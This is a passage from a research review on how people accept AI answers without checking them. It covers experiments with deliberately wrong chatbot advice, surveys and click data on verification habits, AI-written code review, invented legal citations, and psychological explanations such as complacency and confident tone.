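The deadline did not make people rely noticeably more on the chatbot. Hurried people opened the chat on 49.9% of the puzzles and followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 53.9% and 74.6% for people without a deadline. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they found that time pressure made people more likely to adopt a wrong answer rather than reject it and solve the puzzle, but the result only just reached statistical significance. Part of the effect arose because hurried people who rejected the chatbot's answer often got the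 puzzle wrong anyway. The share who rejected a wrong answer and solved the puzzle fell by about 12 percentage points, while the share who rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8.

A right answer from the chatbot largely made up for the lost time. Hurried people who opened the chat at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles the chatbot got right, far more than unhurried people solved alone, and 12.1% of those it got wrong. They had chosen to use the chat, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

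Study 3 recruited 450 people online and gave 238 of them a reason to be careful. They earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and the survey told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. The other 212 got no bonus and no feedback. The table shows how often people in each experiment followed the chatbot after asking it.

| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
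|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Pay and feedback made people better at telling right advice from wrong. Without them, people in Study 3 overrode 20.0% of the wrong answers and 12.4% of the right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. With them, people overrode 42.3% of the wrong answers and 7.8% of the right ones.

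People who got pay and feedback still followed most of the wrong answers. Pay and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2% on the puzzle that people did alone, but only from 30.7% to 45.5% on puzzles with a wrong chatbot answer. The drop in accuracy from a misleading chatbot therefore grew from about 12 points to about 19. This growth may be chance, because each person did only one puzzle alone. But some growth would make sense, since a wrong answer can only lower accuracy on puzzles that a person would otherwise have solved, and motivated people solve more puzzles.

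### Surrender or offloading?

Shaw and Nave observed people adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, which they call "cognitive surrender". They start from the psychological account that Daniel Kahneman popularised in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, in which people think in a quick, intuitive way (System 1) and a slow, deliberate way (System 2). They add a System 3 for reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head.

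Shaw and Nave contrast surrender with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a step to a tool but still directs and judges the reasoning, as when someone works out which sum to do and does it on a calculator. A person who surrenders stops deliberating and takes the AI's answer as their own. They also distinguish surrender, which they see as a broad habit of dependence, from automation bias, which they describe as particular errors. They don't think surrender is always irrational, since a person may do well to defer to a system that is usually better.

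When people consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer, they adopted it in 73.2% of cases, which the study counted as surrender. In 19.7% they rejected it and solved the puzzle, which counted as offloading. In the other 7.1% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. With pay and feedback, surrender fell to 57.9% and offloading rose to 37.1%.

These categories record outcomes, but the theory is about how people think. Someone who reads the chatbot's explanation carefully, is convinced and adopts the answer counts as having surrendered. Someone who opens the chat, ignores it and solves the puzzle alone counts as having offloaded. The 73.2% is therefore a good measure of how often people adopted wrong answers, but it is weak evidence of how often they stopped thinking.

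Shaw and Nave argue against one simpler explanation, that people were applying a rule of thumb about a tool they believed to be accurate. They say feedback that exposed the chatbot's mistakes should have weakened such a rule, yet surrender persisted. But feedback did reduce surrender, at least in combination with pay. People also had little time to learn. Each person could use the chatbot on six puzzles, and if they used it on about half, they would have seen only one or two wrong answers on average.

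The puzzles are another weakness. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), which proposes a newer measure of reflective thinking, reports sustained criticism of the Cognitive Reflection Test and calls for a test without overused classic items. Someone who remembers the solution to the bat-and-ball puzzle can reject a wrong answer without reflecting. Shaw and Nave used adapted items, which should reduce this problem, though people may still recognise the trick.

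In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the school's publication, Nave said he feared that people might lose "our capacity to think" as they come to rely on AI. The experiments observed each person for a single session, so they did not test that long-term effect. Shaw asked when handing over one's thinking is a good idea and how to discourage it in settings such as health care and education, which is closer to what the experiments tested.

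### What people do after seeing a tool fail

Study 3 combined money with feedback, so it can't show which of them made people more careful. Two other teams have studied money and feedback more or less separately.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured how much people would pay to use an AI tool after seeing its mistakes. Each of 577 adults in the United States watched the tool try to draw ten diagrams of linked boxes from written descriptions. A sketch showed what each diagram should look like, so anyone could see whether the tool had succeeded. It failed on one, three or five of the ten, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

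Each person then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. They had to write the descriptions themselves and earned 50 cents if the tool drew the right diagram. For each diagram the computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

People who had seen the tool fail once in ten tries bid an average of 27 cents for it, compared with 24 cents after three failures and 21 cents after five. Seeing more errors therefore reduced reliance only slightly. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents rather than 6. People may have doubted their own skill at writing descriptions or disliked the gamble, and either would have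 lowered their bids.

Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, reasoning that a tool that fails at simple things looks unpredictable. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a questionnaire, however, people who had watched the tool fail on easy diagrams lowered their expectations of AI more. In an unplanned analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI did bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones.

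This result matters for language models because their performance is so uneven. An ordinary user can spot a failure on an easy task but may miss one on a hard task. If seeing a tool fail only slightly reduces people's use of it, it does little to protect them from the failures they can't see. However, the bids measure how much people wanted to use the tool. The experiment didn't test whether people who had seen it fail would then accept a particular wrong output.

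The mild response also contrasts with earlier research on algorithm aversion. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make even minor mistakes, and judged it more harshly than they judged a human adviser. The diagram experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people were more forgiving of the AI than they would have been of a person.

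### Losing "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested financial incentives without feedback in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They also measured whether people would suspend judgement by declining to answer, which Shaw and Nave had not. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people recruited online.

Everyone was asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, or the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. People rarely write about such details online, so a language model trained mostly on text is likely to invent them. The researchers used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash model because it was easy to build into their survey. It got the questions wrong almost every time.

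In Study 1a, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the model each question declined only 6%. The researchers counted blank replies, random typing and "I don't know" as declining, but counted a hesitant guess as an answer. Because the live model failed to reply to about a tenth of the requests, the survey in Study 1b instead showed anyone who asked for help one of three recorded answers, picked at random. In that study, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

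The people here who said "I don't know" less often answered more questions but got fewer of them right. Saying it less often is not a bad sign in itself, because people who have just looked something up have less reason to say it. The next three experiments measured accuracy and varied the stakes. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. For the others, answers did not affect pay.

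| Condition | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without stakes, people who had the AI were right 9.2% of the time over the three studies, compared with 27.5% for people who did not. If the AI had only persuaded people to answer when they would otherwise have declined, it would have added wrong answers without removing right ones. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people gave up right answers they knew, or could have reached, for the AI's wrong ones.

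The researchers don't report how many answers matched the AI's, so these experiments have no follow rate to compare with Shaw and Nave's. The accuracy figures are consistent with frequent copying. One of the AI's 18 recorded answers, that the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green, was on the researchers' list of acceptable answers. Someone who always copied would have scored about 6%, and people in Study 4 who had the AI and no stakes scored 7%.

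Study 2 also asked people how confident they were in each answer. Without stakes, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 among people without AI and 75.9 among people with it. With stakes, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. People with the AI were much more confident but were right far less often, and this mismatch was wider than the one Shaw and Nave had found with the puzzles.

### What the stakes changed

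Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the predictions that stakes would make people decline more often and that the AI would weaken this effect. In Study 2, however, stakes had no significant effect on declining, with or without AI. The researchers suspected that people had forgotten the payment rule, which the survey explained only once, or that asking for confidence ratings had encouraged guessing. For Study 3 they dropped the ratings and repeated the rule with every question.

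This time the stakes did make people decline more often, by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it. In Study 4 the increases were 5 points without AI and 6 with it, and only the increase with AI was statistically significant. The AI did not significantly weaken the effect of the stakes in any of the three studies. The researchers conclude that AI and the stakes worked largely independently, but that depends on measuring the increases in percentage points. With AI, the rate of declining started at 1% or 2% and rose several times over in Studies 3 and 4, whereas without AI it never rose by as much as a third. Neither measure supports the prediction that AI would weaken the effect of the stakes.

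People with the AI still declined to answer far less often than people without it. A right answer won 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering made money on average only if a person was more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 2, people with the AI rated their confidence at well over 50, so by their own estimate they had little reason to decline.

The stakes had a clearer effect on how people used the AI. In Study 2, people asked for its advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.44 when it was not. In Study 3, the figures were 4.53 and 5.27. Stakes raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points in all three studies when people had AI, but only in Study 2 when they didn't. The researchers didn't record whether people looked up answers elsewhere, so some of the gain may have come from searching.

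Shaw and Nave's combination of pay and feedback raised accuracy on the misleading puzzles by about 15 points. Feedback may explain much of that gain, but the tasks differ too much to be sure. Trying harder can help a person solve a puzzle, but it can't help them recall the colour of a cartoon turtle they never noticed. The sums were also small, although the flat fee for taking part was only 30 pence.

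In Study 4, one of the recorded AI answers appeared next to every question without people having to ask for it, much as search engines now show AI summaries above their results. The effect on declining to answer was as large as before, so it does not depend on people choosing to consult the AI. The experiments had no group with advice from a human, a search engine or an accurate AI. They show that a confident wrong answer from an AI can nearly eliminate "I don't know" responses, but not that it does so more than one from another source.

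### How realistic were the errors?

No other team appears to have repeated Shaw and Nave's experiment directly. Shaw and Nave found similar results in a small online sample of 81 people and in the control groups of their later studies. The closest independent support comes from Marcoccia and colleagues, who used different questions and a different model and also found that wrong AI answers made people less accurate and more confident.

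Both teams made their chatbots much less reliable than the ones people normally use. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reproduces results that Hagendorff and colleagues published in 2023 for 150 new trick puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test. People solved 38% of them and ChatGPT-4 solved 96%. Shaw and Nave made GPT-4o fail on about half of their puzzles, though it would probably have solved most of them otherwise. This let them collect hundreds of wrong answers from a few hundred people and assign them at random. But participants may have trusted the chatbot because of their experience with better ones, and nobody warned them that this one was different. In longer use, they might have noticed its errors and stopped asking it.

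The film questions have the same limitation. In July 2026 Marcoccia and colleagues put them to three newer models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. About 13 of the 18 replies were right by the researchers' list of acceptable answers. All three models correctly described the hairstyle, the football uniform and the pet cat in the questions, but none identified Monica's vehicle, a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo. GPT-5.5 answered that it was a scooter, and Gemini replied that she did not drive a car of her own. Claude named a 2016 Toyota Auris and cited an online database of cars in films. Someone who had just received three right answers from Claude would have had little reason to doubt its answer about the car.

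## Do people check AI answers in everyday use and at work?

Most Americans say they trust AI answers only some of the time or hardly ever, yet only a minority of users say they check them regularly. People who see an AI summary above their search results rarely open the sources it cites. At one software company, AI came to write most of the code, and human reviewers commented on a shrinking share of it. This evidence shows how often people check but not how many errors they miss, because nobody marks the wrong answers in ordinary life, whereas experimenters know which answers are wrong because they plant the errors.

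### What people say

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half use chatbots, and about a quarter use them every day. Four in ten use them to search for information, and 38% of people with jobs use them at work. Six in ten said they had read the AI summaries in search results, and another tenth weren't sure. Three in ten said chatbots help keep them informed, while 5% said chatbots make them less informed.

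A Quinnipiac University poll published the next month found that 51% of Americans use AI for research (AI Directory, 2026). But 27% hardly ever trust the information it produces, 49% trust it only some of the time, 18% most of the time and 3% almost always. Using a source one doesn't trust is sensible if one treats its answers as leads and checks them.

Many chatbot users don't regularly check the answers they get. The security company F-Secure (2026) found that 89.5% of users think checking is fully or mostly their own responsibility. But only 29.9% said they check regularly, while 34.6% check sometimes and 35.5% rarely or never. If the same people answered both questions, at least 59.6% accept the responsibility but don't check regularly.

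The National Law Review's press release *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* reports that 17.4% of AI users always verify what they get and about 12% rarely or never do, a third of F-Secure's figure. The two surveys offered different answer options, and "regularly" may mean every time to one person and once a week to another. Neither survey can show whether people check the answers that matter. Someone who checks a drug dose but not a film recommendation may be checking sensibly, but would count as checking "only sometimes".

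Both surveys also rely on people's memory of their own behaviour. Nine in ten users believe they ought to check, so some probably overstate how often they do, and the true rates may be lower than the reported ones.

The press release also reports that 72% of AI users check answers on Google and 46% look at the sources the AI tool provides. But Google now puts an AI summary above many of its results, so someone who checks a chatbot's answer there may be comparing it with another AI answer.

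### Do readers open the sources?

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records, which don't depend on memory. In March 2025, 900 American adults let software track their browsing, and they made 68,879 different Google searches. When the researchers repeated those searches in April, about 18% produced an "AI Overview", Google's name for its summaries. The typical summary was 67 words long, and 88% cited at least three sources.

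People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of their visits to pages with one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They closed the browser after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one. The 1% is probably a slight undercount because Pew matched clicks only against the first three sources in each summary, but only a very large correction would make opening cited sources common.

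Google's summaries appear more often for long searches and for questions, and someone who types a question may only want a short answer. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) therefore reanalysed the same records, allowing for the length and form of each search and for each person's clicking habits. The difference remained, and they estimate that for a two-word search that wasn't a question, the odds of clicking on a result were about half as high when a summary appeared. They don't call this an effect of the summaries, because people's reasons for searching could still differ in ways the wording doesn't reveal.

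A randomised experiment settles that point. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who installed an extension in their Chrome browser for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension deleted AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of both groups noticed no change or weren't sure. (The rest used Google's conversational "AI Mode" for every search, but so many of them dropped out or found ways round it that Agarwal and Sen treat their results as exploratory.)

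Google produced a summary for about 42% of the searches. The table gives the average number of clicks to outside websites, excluding advertisements.

| Type of search | Clicks per search, summaries left in place | Clicks per search, summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Summary at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Summary lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Google produced no summary | 0.63 | 0.66 |

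Summaries reduced clicks by 38% where they appeared, and the whole effect came from summaries at the top of the page. Searches ended without any such click 72% of the time with summaries and 54% of the time without them. Where Google produced no summary, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. In a later article with slightly revised figures, Agarwal and Sen add that the sources cited in the summaries received only about 8% of all clicks.

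The fall in clicks shows that people in the experiment read fewer sources, but not quite that they checked fewer answers. Before Google had summaries, people opened a page to find the answer, and few were testing one they already had. Still, a person who opens the page can see who wrote it, when, and what the surrounding text says, and could notice a problem without looking for one. People who read only the summary lose that chance, and they don't seem to miss it. At the end of the two weeks, the two groups gave similar ratings for how easily they had found information and how good the results were.

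A search can also end without a click when no AI is involved. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis by the research firm SparkToro, which found that as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to an outside website. That figure covers all kinds of searches. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, half of the searches for which Google produced no summary also ended without a click.

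Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people, mostly young women, use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. The participants looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a day out, thinking aloud as they worked. They knew that chatbots invent things, and many said they would check anything with real consequences. But in most cases, seeing that an answer had citations was enough to satisfy them, without opening the sources. One said of opening a cited page, "I don't want to spend more time on it."

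Another participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and pointed approvingly to a link that seemed to come from a hospital trust. When the interviewer asked what the website was about, it turned out to offer training in how to talk to people in distress, with "thyme" as part of a mnemonic. The participant still thought the answer was correct because it sounded logical, but began to wonder.

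This was a small study of easy tasks, so it can't give a rate. It does show how a citation can discourage the checking it is meant to support. A model can attach a real but irrelevant page to an invented claim, and a reader who takes the link as proof won't discover the mismatch. Participants said they would fall back on a search engine to verify Copilot's answers, but this check has a similar weakness because Copilot had already used a web search to write them.

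### Office work

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues asked 319 people who use generative AI in their jobs when they thought critically about it, and collected 936 examples from their work. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. The critical thinking they reported had shifted towards verifying information, fitting the AI's responses into their work and overseeing the task.

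All of this is self-reported, which is a particular problem here because people who accept an answer without thinking may not remember doing so or may not think it worth mentioning. The survey also can't show whether trust in the AI makes people less critical, or whether people who never look closely find few errors and so come to trust it.

AI companies have a more direct view because they can see what their users type. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* examines nearly 10,000 anonymised conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from January 2026, according to The Decoder. In 12.3% of them, Claude produced an "artifact", a finished item such as a document, code or an interactive tool.

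People who got an artifact from Claude were 14.7 percentage points more likely than other users to clarify their goal and 13.4 points more likely to give examples. Afterwards, however, they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning. Anthropic finds this reduced scrutiny noteworthy because Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks.

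One explanation is that a finished-looking document discourages questions. Another is that people check documents and code outside the conversation. A programmer tests code by running it, and a manager may correct a report in a word processor or send it to a colleague. Anthropic's figures measure how often people challenge Claude in the conversation, so they would miss a user who fixes an error without mentioning it. The figures are consistent with the idea that polish lowers scrutiny, but they don't establish it.

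### Who reads the code?

Software companies keep better records of checking than most employers do. A programmer who wants to change shared code submits the change as a "pull request", and a colleague normally reviews it before it goes in. The system logs who reviewed it, when, and what they wrote.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. It was making three times as many changes as in early 2025 with only one and a half times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

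| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human-written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests approved without any comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three reviews a month but silently approved roughly twice as many pull requests as before. A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong or only a glance, and the logs don't record which.

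The share of changes with a human comment fell, but their number rose by about two-thirds because the total volume roughly tripled. For every 100 changes made before the growth, there were about 310 afterward, and the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to roughly 99.

He and colleagues found evidence that reviewers were not trusting the machine too much. They compared AI-authored changes with other changes by the same developer in the same month, allowing for size. After the chief technology officer set the target, the AI-authored changes were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to approval or closure. Scrutiny seems to have decreased for all code because there was too much of it. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call that automation bias, since they exclude cases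 in which an employer gives people more decisions than anyone could check. Late in the study, the company also began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which removed the human checks without any individual reviewer choosing to skip them.

The share of code changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the one or two weeks after an AI-authored change. However, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while all changes grew 1.8 times. He and colleagues had no records showing whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a gradual one, because these measures miss undiscovered faults and code that has become harder to maintain. The automated reviewers may also have caught much of what people used to catch.

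The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and was keen to use them, so others may have moved more slowly. But its experience shows, as the surveys and click data can't, that a firm's count of completed work can double while people give each piece less attention, and that the count doesn't measure this decline.

### Courts and a university

Invented citations are the best-documented consequence of not checking. Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about them roughly tripled between the end of 2025 and mid-October 2026. Lawyers can be sanctioned for such citations even if they didn't use a chatbot themselves. RMIT Vietnam's *Living safely with AI* describes an American lawyer whom a state court sanctioned in 2025 for a brief with false citations. He accepted responsibility and said that a law clerk had drafted it with ChatGPT and nobody had independently verified it.

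LoDuca had been in much the same position in the Mata case, when he signed a brief that Schwartz had researched. A second person may not catch an error if each relies on the other to check. The clerk may have expected the lawyer to check the citations, and the lawyer may have assumed that a clerk would only cite cases he had read. Skitka's students who monitored a simulated aircraft in pairs did no better than those who worked alone, even though both members of a pair saw the same screen. A lawyer who receives a finished draft may not know that a chatbot wrote it.

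In the same article, RMIT Vietnam describes an Australian university that relied on an AI detector, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, to accuse thousands of students of academic misconduct in 2024. Students harmed by the detector's errors appealed, and the university reportedly stopped using the tool after finding it ineffective.

A detector's result is harder to check than a citation. Anyone can look up whether a court case exists, but nothing in an essay shows who wrote it. The problem grows with the number of essays. If a detector wrongly flags only one honest essay in a hundred, a university that runs 100,000 honest essays through it will get 1,000 false alarms, however good the tool is at spotting cheats. RMIT Vietnam presents the affair as automation bias. The term fits if staff accused students on the detector's result alone when they could have asked for drafts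 and notes or talked to the student first. A lecturer who asked and found no drafts would have had some evidence beyond the detector's result, though not every honest student keeps drafts.

### Why the recorded cases don't give a rate

It is tempting to take a figure like Charlotin's 2,184 cases as a measure of how careless lawyers are. The number depends on at least three other things as well:

recorded cases = *N* × *w* × *m* × *d*

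Here *N* is the number of citations lawyers get from chatbots, *w* is the share that are false, *m* is the share of false citations that the lawyer misses, and *d* is the share of those that someone later exposes. The formula treats each false citation as a separate case, which is a simplification because one brief often contains several. Carelessness is measured by *m*, which can't be calculated from the total alone.

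Suppose chatbots gave lawyers 200,000 false citations, the lawyers missed 2% of them, and judges or opponents exposed half of the 4,000 that reached a court. The database would contain 2,000 cases. It would contain the same number if there had been only 20,000 false citations and the lawyers had been ten times as careless, missing 20%. The database's growth is just as ambiguous. It could have tripled because more lawyers use chatbots, because they check less, or because judges and opponents have learned what to look for, so it could have grown even while lawyers were becoming more careful.

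Records of AI errors miss the ones people catch early and the ones nobody notices. If a lawyer looks up a citation from an AI, finds nothing and deletes it, the error is never recorded. Nor is a false citation that neither the judge nor the other side looks up. Leaving out the first kind makes people look more careless than they are, and leaving out the second hides harm. Some errors surface only after years. Courts convicted people on figures from the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software before its faults came to light.

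Courts probably expose more AI errors than most workplaces because the other side has a reason to look for mistakes and can check whether a cited decision exists. An internal memo has no opposing side to challenge an invented sales figure, and its readers may have no way to look the figure up. If there are few scandals about AI-written memos, that may only be because nobody is checking them.

An audit could fill part of the gap by looking up every citation in a random sample of all the briefs filed in a court, including those nobody has complained about. That would give an estimate of the share of briefs that contain a false citation. To learn how many false citations lawyers catch before filing, the auditor would also need the chatbot's original answers, which lawyers have good reason to keep private.

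## Why do people accept machine answers without checking?

Researchers have proposed several reasons and tested some much better than others. Experiments show that a monitoring aid makes people miss events they would otherwise catch, that people reject fewer suggestions when rejecting one takes more work, and that a confident tone makes them report fewer errors. The evidence on agreement, shared responsibility and lost skill is mostly correlational. Shaw and Nave's "System 3" theory offers new terms for these patterns, but most of its predictions also follow from older accounts.

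### Attention drifts away from a reliable machine

People who monitor a machine usually have other work to do. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people shift their attention to that work when the machine seems reliable. Usually nothing goes wrong, which reinforces the habit of not checking. People never have to decide to trust the machine, and may not realise how rarely they check it.

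If this is right, people should miss the most errors when several tasks compete for their attention and the machine has worked for a long time without a fault. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer model of an operator, made of simple linked units that learn from experience. The model reproduces the decline in monitoring and the effects of task complexity, variation in the machine's reliability, and returning control to the operator from time to time. Simple learning could therefore produce the pattern, but the model does not show that it does so in pilots.

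Skitka's experiment with a simulated aircraft gives causal evidence, because students with the aid missed far more of the same events than students without it. But the experiment didn't record where the students were looking, so some may have glanced at a gauge and taken the lack of an alert to mean all was well.

Inattention explains why people miss events better than it explains why they follow bad advice. A pilot who isn't looking at the altimeter can't notice the altitude drifting. But a radiologist shown a wrong suggested category beside a mammogram is already looking at the evidence, and someone who types a puzzle into a chatbot has just read the puzzle. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, linking missing advice to complacency and incorrect advice to automation bias.

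The habit may also take longer to form than most experiments last. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) made an AI's first three suggestions all right for some people and all wrong for others. This made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven. People spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three screens and 48 on each later one. Their attention could have faded, but people also get quicker with practice, and everyone saw the same three tables first, so the tables themselves could explain the difference.

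### Checking and disagreeing take effort

Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treats over-reliance as a choice. People weigh the costs and benefits of working on the task against those of relying on the AI. In a simplified form, a person checks an answer if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance, as they see it, that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking would expose the error, *L* is what the error would cost them, and *c* is the effort of checking. Suppose someone thinks a chatbot is wrong one time in ten, expects to catch half of its errors, and would lose $20 by missing one. Checking is then worth a dollar's effort at most.

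Earlier studies had found that people relied on wrong AI answers just as much when the AI explained itself, and some researchers concluded that over-reliance was an inevitable part of human thinking. But if people skip checking because it takes effort, an explanation should help only if it makes checking easier. Vasconcelos tested this in five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected over-reliance. Explanations reduced it under some conditions, so it is not a fixed trait. Mazes are an easy case, however, because anyone can check an answer by tracing the route.

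Beck and colleagues instead varied how much effort it took to disagree. They showed 2,784 people in the United States tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of error that language models make on such tables. Some participants, chosen at random, had to type the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong.

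These people made fewer corrections. The extra step made them more likely to accept wrong figures, as the effort account predicts, but also less likely to reject right ones, so their accuracy did not fall. It was 68%, compared with 66% for people who only had to flag an error, and a regression that controlled for personal characteristics and time spent found no significant difference.

Having to type a number makes it more work to reject a suggestion, not to check it. Someone who has read the table closely enough to know that a figure is wrong has often already found the right one. The extra step may therefore have stopped people from flagging figures on a hunch, which would remove both good and bad corrections. Survey researchers see similar behaviour in settings without AI, where people learn to avoid answers that bring extra questions.

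Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a bonus of 75 pence if they were among the most accurate tenth. The bonus had no meaningful effect, perhaps because most people could not expect to win it. The errors people missed suggest another reason. People caught 82% of the misspelled figures, such as those with two digits swapped, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke the reporting rules, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. When people don't understand what would make an answer wrong, *d* is small, and raising *L* does little.

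A person's attitude to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a favourable view accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. The task can't have influenced their answers, whereas the puzzles may have influenced answers to the trust questionnaire that Shaw and Nave gave people afterwards. But the researchers did not assign attitudes, and people who distrust AI may also be more careful in general.

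The experiment also favoured sceptics, because four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong. Someone who rejected them all would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted them all 43%. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, they would score 5% and 95%. Sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures, so they might have done worse with a more accurate tool.

### A confident tone sounds like a reason to believe

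If people take confident wording as a sign of truth, they should report fewer errors in the same text when it sounds surer. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 online workers. Each saw a picture and a short text about a social situation, with an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether it was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, but the researchers had introduced an error into the rest, either a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. They also randomly varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "possibly", "likely" and "suggests", or "definitely" and "without doubt".

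A confident tone lowered the odds that someone would report an error by about 39% compared with a neutral one. That would reduce a 66% chance of reporting an error to about 54%. People's agreement with the AI's verdict and their trust in it hardly changed. The researchers assigned the tone at random, so they can treat it as the cause. But their estimate pools sound and flawed explanations, and people reported errors in 15.5% of the sound ones too. A confident tone may have made people less willing to report any error, just as typing corrections made people flag fewer figures, right or wrong.

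The kind of error mattered more than the tone. People reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, and only 39% of those with a missing step. A missing step leaves no odd sentence to notice. Missing steps were also the most common error that Park and colleagues found in the reasoning of six AI models that handle both images and text.

People probably notice fewer errors than this in ordinary use, because the survey asked them directly whether the reasoning contained one. Respondents could also check invented details against the picture in front of them, whereas a lawyer who reads an invented court decision in a chat window has nothing beside it to check it against.

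Tone is only one part of fluency, which is how easily a reader can follow a text. Shaw and Nave think people treat a chatbot's fluent, confident replies as authoritative and so feel less need to think them through. They did not vary how fluent the replies were, so their experiments don't test this idea. The idea is plausible because fluency has been a useful clue to a human writer's knowledge, though it is misleading when the writer is a language model. For example, a person who can write a citation in perfect legal form has usually had some legal training.

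### Agreement and flattery

People may also pay less attention to an argument when they already like its conclusion. In the experiment on tone, people who agreed more with the AI's verdict reported fewer errors in its reasoning (correlation −0.29), as did people who trusted the AI more (−0.45). Park and colleagues conclude that people who share a verdict are less likely to examine how the AI reached it.

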